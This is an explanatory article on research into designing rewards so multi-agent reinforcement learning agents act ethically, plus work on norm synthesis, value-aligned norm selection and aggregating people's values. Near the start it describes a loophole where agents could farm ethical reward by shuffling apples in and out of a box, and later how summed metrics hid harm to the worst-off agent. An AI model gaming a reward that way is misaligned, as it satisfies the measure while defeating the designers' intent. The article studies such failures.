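$$-w + 0.8\,(2.34w - 1)$$

which is positive for any weight above about 0.92. A designer who raised the weight to be safe would teach the agents to shuffle apples in and out of the box. Ranking the norm above the good deed, as the group's later extension to several values allows, would close the loophole.

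The group also tried keeping the two rewards separate and letting the agents rank them. When the agents put ethics first, both survived, although the more efficient one ended with about five fewer apples than it did under the merged reward. When they put their own objective first, only the more efficient agent survived. This illustrates why the group prefers to merge the rewards.

### Larger environments without a proof

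Computing each weight took an hour and training took 24 hours, even though the game was tiny and the agents used a simplified description of it with 18,432 states. Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, explains that the group had to shrink the original game to a 3 × 4 grid with two agents because the exact method scales poorly. Mayoral-Macau's doctoral project at the IIIA is to make the method work in realistic environments.

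The new version replaces tabular learning with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate what to do in states the agent has never encountered. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) describe the assumptions of the 2023 theorem as "hardly true" in large environments, and they know of no deep learning algorithm that is certain to find the best policy. Their method therefore does not guarantee that the agents will be ethical.

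*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, gives the fullest account. López-Sánchez is the fifth of its seven authors. Its gathering game has five agents, more than $10^{64}$ states and partial observation, so each agent sees only some of what is going on. Each agent needs 40 apples within 500 steps, and the box holds 15. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple, and inefficient ones in 15%. In one environment 40% of the agents are efficient, and in another 80% are.

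The procedure starts by training a reference policy that shows how ethical the agents can be. The training is lexicographic, meaning that the agents first improve their ethical return and then pursue individual reward as long as this doesn't lower their ethical return. No lexicographic algorithm existed for several agents using neural networks, so the group extended a single-agent one.

The authors then look for the smallest weight at which agents with a merged reward do about as well ethically as the reference. To test a weight, they train the agents with it, add up their ethical returns and check that the total is within 4 points of the reference total. They choose which weights to test by binary search, which halves the range of candidates each time. The range starts at 0 to 10, so they test 5 first, then search below 5 if it passes or above 5 if it fails.

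In the environment with 40% efficient agents, ethical weights of 5 and 2.5 passed, while 1.25, 1.875, 2.19 and 2.34 failed, so the authors chose 2.5. In the other environment, they arrived at about 1.72. Each environment took seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search, and the search runs averaged 70 million steps each.

Binary search needs few training runs, but it assumes that every weight above some threshold passes and every weight below it fails. Deep learning is noisy, and each weight is tested with only one training run. A misleading result could make the search discard the half of the range that contains the threshold, and it would never return to that half.

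The authors then trained new agents with the chosen weights, this time with each agent learning independently, and recorded how often all five survived:

| Share of efficient agents | No ethical rewards | Merged reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 66% | 98% | 99% |

These are strong results for a method without a guarantee, and they come from an environment far beyond what the exact method can handle. However, the survival rates don't show that one agent did worse. In the environment with 80% efficient agents, the one inefficient agent had an individual return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. The efficient agents had learned to gather faster, which left less for the agent that most needed help. Because an agent loses a point for every step below the threshold, the inefficient agent probably also spent longer in need before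 it was safe.

The test for choosing a weight could not have detected this, because it uses only the ethical returns summed over all agents, and those totals were almost identical (29.3 for the new agents and 29.1 for the reference). As in the smaller game, the ethical reward counts donations but doesn't measure how the recipient fares. A designer who cares about the worst-off agent would have to check that agent's return separately or include it in the reward.

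A very large weight does not solve the problem. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 or more reduced individual returns and improved ethical returns only marginally. In the earlier 2025 paper, which used different settings, the two efficient agents had individual returns of about −138 and −165 with a weight of 10, compared with −125 and −138 with a weight of 2.6. Their ethical returns were as good or slightly better with the lower weight. The exact theorem allows any weight above the minimum because it assumes that agents will find the best policy, which neural networks may fail to do.

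The group still hopes that any outside agent trained in such an environment will learn to behave ethically, whatever algorithm it uses. The evidence for this is limited, because the algorithms that chose the weights and the one that tested them are all variants of proximal policy optimisation. The formal aim has also become weaker. In 2020 the group wanted every Nash equilibrium to be ethical, and in 2023 it wanted ethical conduct to be dominant. The approximate method requires only that at least one equilibrium be ethical. Others may not be, and a different algorithm might lead the agents to one of those.

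## How should a society's norms be chosen, and whose values count?

Before rewards can be designed, someone has to decide which norms the agents should follow and which actions deserve praise. Since the mid-2000s, López-Sánchez has also worked on how to make that decision. Her earlier papers deal with rules that keep a system of agents running smoothly. Her later work adds moral values, which make the decision harder because people disagree about them.

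### Rules that change with behaviour

An electronic institution is software that sets rules for what agents built by different people may do in each circumstance, much as an auction house sets rules for bidders. Rules that suit one group of agents may fail with another. *Norm Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions with Multiple Goals*, by Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, therefore studies institutions that revise their own rules to keep meeting their goals.

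*Adapting Autonomic Electronic Institutions to Heterogeneous Agent Societies* (Bou, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2009) adapts a society's rules to its agents using case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. The software compares the agents' current behaviour with past cases and starts from the rules that worked in the closest one. Tests in simulated traffic showed statistically that it could adapt to different mixtures of drivers.

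Suppose a driver gains 3 points by ignoring the right of way, and the police catch half of all offenders. With a fine of 5 points, an offender loses 2.5 on average and still comes out ahead. Raising the fine to 7 increases the average loss to 3.5, which is more than the driver gains. If drivers arrive who are more impatient and gain 4 points by pushing ahead, the institution has to raise the fine above 8 or catch more offenders.

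The later work on rewards follows the same reasoning. In both cases, the designer cannot rewrite the agents and so changes the consequences of their actions, and the fine is calculated in essentially the same way as the ethical weight. But the institution keeps adjusting its rules while the system runs, without a proof that they will work, whereas the reward method calculates a weight once, with a proof, for agents whose task rewards the designer already knows. If agents with different tasks arrive, the designer has to recalculate the weight. The older approach was built to handle such arrivals, which are probably normal in an open system.

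### Generating norms from collisions

An adaptive institution can start from rules that people have written, whereas norm synthesis generates the rules automatically. Morales (2015) wrote a doctoral thesis on norm synthesis under López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar. The group's best-documented system is IRON, which Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues tested on simulated traffic (*IRON*).

IRON monitors the junction while cars drive through it. When two cars collide, it examines what each driver could see just beforehand and what the driver did. It then creates a norm that prohibits that action in that situation, such as "do not move forward when a car is approaching from your left". One collision is weak evidence, so IRON then checks whether each norm is effective, meaning that drivers who obey it avoid collisions, and necessary, meaning that drivers who break it tend to have them. IRON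 drops norms that do badly and merges specific norms that do well into a more general one.

For example, suppose drivers obey a norm 100 times and have 3 collisions, and break it 20 times and have 15. The norm is effective 97% of the time and necessary 75% of the time, so it is worth keeping. If the 20 violations had led to only one collision, the norm would mostly have made cars wait unnecessarily. Some disobedience is useful because without it the system would have no evidence about which norms are unnecessary.

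Norms that pass these checks individually can still fail in combination. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), a paper by another group, describes one norm that requires drivers to stop for a car on their left and another that requires them to stop for a car on their right. Together, the norms prevent collisions but create a deadlock, which a system that counts only collisions would not detect.

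According to Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues, IRON regulated traffic successfully even when some cars ignored the norms. They then applied it to a virtual community. In online communities, users' complaints about content can take the place of collisions. This makes the method less neutral, because people complain about different things, whereas everyone agrees that a crash is bad. A group that complains often enough could get harmless posts banned.

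Agents also need a reason to comply. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) used norm synthesis to search for norms that coordinate agents effectively and are already rational for each agent to follow. The 2020 work on moral dilemmas has a similar aim, but it starts with the rule and designs rewards that give agents a reason to obey it.

### Choosing norms that support values

Norms that keep traffic moving may still be unfair or unkind. Marc Serramia's work with López-Sánchez and others gives a decision-maker a way to choose among candidate norms according to the values they support. In simplified form, the problem is to find the set of norms that maximises

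$$\sum_{n} x_n \sum_{v} u_v\, s_v(n)$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if norm $n$ is in the set and 0 if it isn't, $s_v(n)$ measures how much the norm supports value $v$, and $u_v$ is larger for values that rank higher. The set has to be sound, meaning that no two of its norms are incompatible and none makes another redundant.

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, illustrate soundness with three candidate norms for the civility game. The scores below are invented, for a society that ranks civility above convenience:

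| Candidate norm | Civility | Convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may kick garbage out of their way | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Agents must clean up garbage in their way | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Agents must clean up all garbage they see | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The first norm is incompatible with the other two, and the third makes the second redundant, so the society can adopt only one. If civility counts twice as much as convenience, the norms total −0.4, 1.0 and 0.9, so the society adopts the second, which requires agents to clean up only what is in their way. If civility counts three times as much, the third norm is chosen, by 1.8 to 1.6. Without the rule against redundancy, the society would adopt both cleaning norms at double weight, for a total of 1.9, although the second adds nothing to the third.

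A ranking alone doesn't determine whether civility should count two or three times as much as convenience. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramià, 2021) describes work on both quantitative methods, which use such weights, and qualitative ones. If any gain in civility outweighs any loss of convenience, the society can choose the third norm without further calculation, but it then has to accept all the inconvenience that norm brings.

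Twenty compatible candidate norms can form more than a million sets, so the authors use standard optimisation software. Justifying the scores is harder. Serramia and colleagues note that earlier work often assumed a function linking norms to values without defining it mathematically. The 2023 paper's main contribution is to derive this function from judgements about actions. Each value gives every action two scores between −1 and 1, one for performing it and one for not performing it. An obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and bad to skip. A permission promotes it if the action is good to perform, and a prohibition does so if the action is bad to perform and good to skip.

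The second score lets the method distinguish duties from generosity. For example, giving to charity might score 0.8 and not giving might score 0. A permission to give then promotes beneficence, but an obligation isn't justified because not giving isn't bad. The reward method also separates the normative and evaluative parts of a value, but it then requires the most praiseworthy behaviour available. The norm-selection method seems closer to how people usually think about good deeds.

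The decision-maker must still supply the candidate norms, and the authors assume that all of them are beneficial. Norm synthesis could help supply them, and the 2023 paper uses a simplified version of a definition of norms from Morales's work. But a set of norms that supports the right values has no effect if the agents ignore it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, lists the definition of value alignment used by Serramia and colleagues among several competing ones, and notes that it concerns the alignment of norms with values.

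### Combining different people's values

All of this assumes that a society has one set of values. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), on which López-Sánchez is the fourth of five authors, addresses what to do when its members disagree. People may rank values differently and may also interpret the same value differently. For example, wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, while the paper notes that Asian cultures may favour white.

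The method represents each person's value system as a list of numbers and looks for the list that is closest to everyone's. For a single number, such as how strongly each person $i$ prefers one value to another, it finds the consensus $x$ that minimises

$$\left[\sum_i w_i\,|r_i - x|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

where $r_i$ is the person's preference, $w_i$ is their influence and $p$ is at least 1. A larger $p$ makes large disagreements count for more. When $p$ is 1, a disagreement of 0.6 counts six times as much as one of 0.1. When $p$ is 3, it counts 216 times as much.

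Suppose three people with equal influence rate their preference for security over freedom at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, where 0.5 means indifference:

| $p$ | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

At $p = 1$ the consensus is the median, and the group prefers freedom, as two of its three members do. At $p = 2$ it is the average. At $p = \infty$ it lies halfway between the two most extreme people, and the group now prefers security. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the $p = 1$ solution utilitarian and the $p = \infty$ solution egalitarian, and they connect the egalitarian one with John Rawls's concern for the worst-off member of society. In this method, though, the "worst-off" person is whoever disagrees most with the result, regardless of their wealth, power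 or need.

The two ends of the scale also respond differently to exaggeration. If the third person claims a preference of 1.0 instead of 0.9, the median stays at 0.30, but the egalitarian consensus moves from 0.55 to 0.60. The egalitarian rule is meant to protect minorities, but it also rewards people for overstating their views.

### What the survey data show

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey programme. They compared two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and took the share of people in each country who called religion important as that country's preference for religiosity. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, added results for intermediate values of $p$. Numbers above 0.5 mean that the consensus prefers religiosity:

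| $p$ | All countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the consensus reverses between $p = 2$ and $p = 3$. In the consensus, adoption by same-sex couples also shifts from promoting permissiveness at $p = 1$ (0.187) to slightly demoting it at $p = \infty$ (−0.077).

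Population makes no difference at $p = \infty$ because the weights drop out of the formula. The figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and the Czech Republic, at 0.22. The other 32 countries could hold any preferences between those two without changing the result, which makes this an odd kind of fairness.

The paper presents the example only to illustrate the method, not to give realistic insights into European values. That caution is justified because the study measures what permissiveness implies by asking how non-religious people judge adoption and divorce, and someone who doesn't consider religion important need not prefer permissiveness.

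The 2024 paper also uses data from a 2020 consultation in which residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. The researchers used these answers to estimate how 795 people ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. At $p = 1$, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first. From $p = 2$ to $p = 10$, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second, with the other three tied. At $p = \infty$, all five tied.

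Moving from $p = 1$ to $p = \infty$ reduced the largest disagreement from three places in the ranking to two and raised the average disagreement by 8%. The resulting consensus is of no use for choosing an energy policy, even though it seems to include the minority with little added disagreement overall. The method did worse at identifying which values each policy serves. The researchers had estimated from each person's choices and explanations whether a value was relevant to a policy, coded as 1 or 0. The egalitarian consensus was 0.5 for every pair of value and policy. The utilitarian consensus was always 0, because no pair had majority support. The average was more informative, showing, for instance, that 45% of participants linked leadership with the policy of putting the municipality in charge.

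### Is the aggregation rule a moral choice?

Lera-Leri and colleagues accept that it is. They call $p$ the "ethical principle" and say that choosing $p$ and the weights means deciding whether to lean towards the majority or towards divergent opinions. In 2024 they added that the decision-maker must weigh a better fit for the minority against a worse average fit for everyone else. They also calculate the value of $p$ at which the consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian results, which was about 3 in the Dutch case. The decision-maker can compare a given $p$ with this value to see which result it leans towards, but the comparison doesn't show which one it should favour.

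In future work, they plan to let each person choose their own $p$. That would give people more say, but someone would still have to choose a rule for combining their choices, which raises the same question again. Choosing the weights is also a moral decision. Counting countries equally gives Iceland as much influence as Germany, and the Dutch consultation counted only the people who took part.

The method combines people's interpretations of values separately from their preferences among values, which can hide unanimous support for a policy. Suppose Ana cares only about fairness and thinks a policy fully promotes it (1) but harms freedom (−1). Ben cares only about freedom and thinks the policy fully promotes it (1) but harms fairness (−1). Both support the policy. Averaging their judgements gives 0 for each value, and averaging their preferences makes the two values equally important. A machine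 that scored policies by weighting their effects on each value would therefore give this one a neutral score of 0, despite their support. The authors present the separation as an advantage because it lets the decision-maker use a different $p$ for each step, but a cautious designer should also check the consensus against people's overall judgements of the policies.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that asks people to compare pairs of behaviours, both on each value and overall. It uses their answers to learn a reward for each value, shared by the whole society, and to sort people into groups that weigh the values differently. It trains a policy for each group rather than seeking a single consensus.

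They tested it on simulated people whose preferences they had set. In a firefighting task with 15 people and five value systems, the algorithm usually found four groups, and a group's value system agreed with its members on 96.8% of comparisons. An earlier method that also learns from preferences reached 92.2%. In the car simulation from the Barcelona group's 2026 article, with 28 people and 14 value systems, the new algorithm found four to six groups, with 90.8% agreement. The learned policies were less exact. In the firefighting task, only 47% of the groups' weightings led to a policy among the best possible, although most of the others came close.

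Separate groups suit a product that can behave differently for each user, such as a route planner, but they don't help with a decision that applies to everyone, such as a speed limit. The algorithm also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it, whereas Lera-Leri and colleagues allow for both kinds of disagreement. Finally, the algorithm trades accuracy for fewer, more distinct groups, which is itself a moral choice because a small minority may end up in a group that represents it poorly.

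### From a consensus to a reward

In principle, a designer could use these methods in sequence to combine people's value systems, choose norms that support the result, turn the norms into rewards and calculate the ethical weight. The papers behind them have authors and ideas in common. The norm-selection and reward papers both score actions from −1 to 1 and use the civility game. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) discusses them together as ways of using an ordered set of values.

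The chain is still a proposal. Serramia and colleagues choose norms from survey data and Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate a consensus, but neither group trains an agent on the result. The 2024 aggregation paper describes itself as a step towards AI systems that align with a diverse group, and cites the reward papers only as separate research.

The parts could not be joined simply by passing numbers from one to the next. The 2026 method for several values requires them in a strict order, but every consensus from the Dutch data contained ties. A designer would also have to decide how negative a judgement must be to become a prohibition. That threshold could matter a lot for a score like adoption's −0.077, where a small change in $p$ or in the weights could turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. The combined norms and praiseworthy actions might also conflict, in which case no ethical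 policy would exist.

The group weights learned by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues can't be used directly as the Barcelona weights either. They represent how much people care about each value, whereas the Barcelona weights are only incentives.
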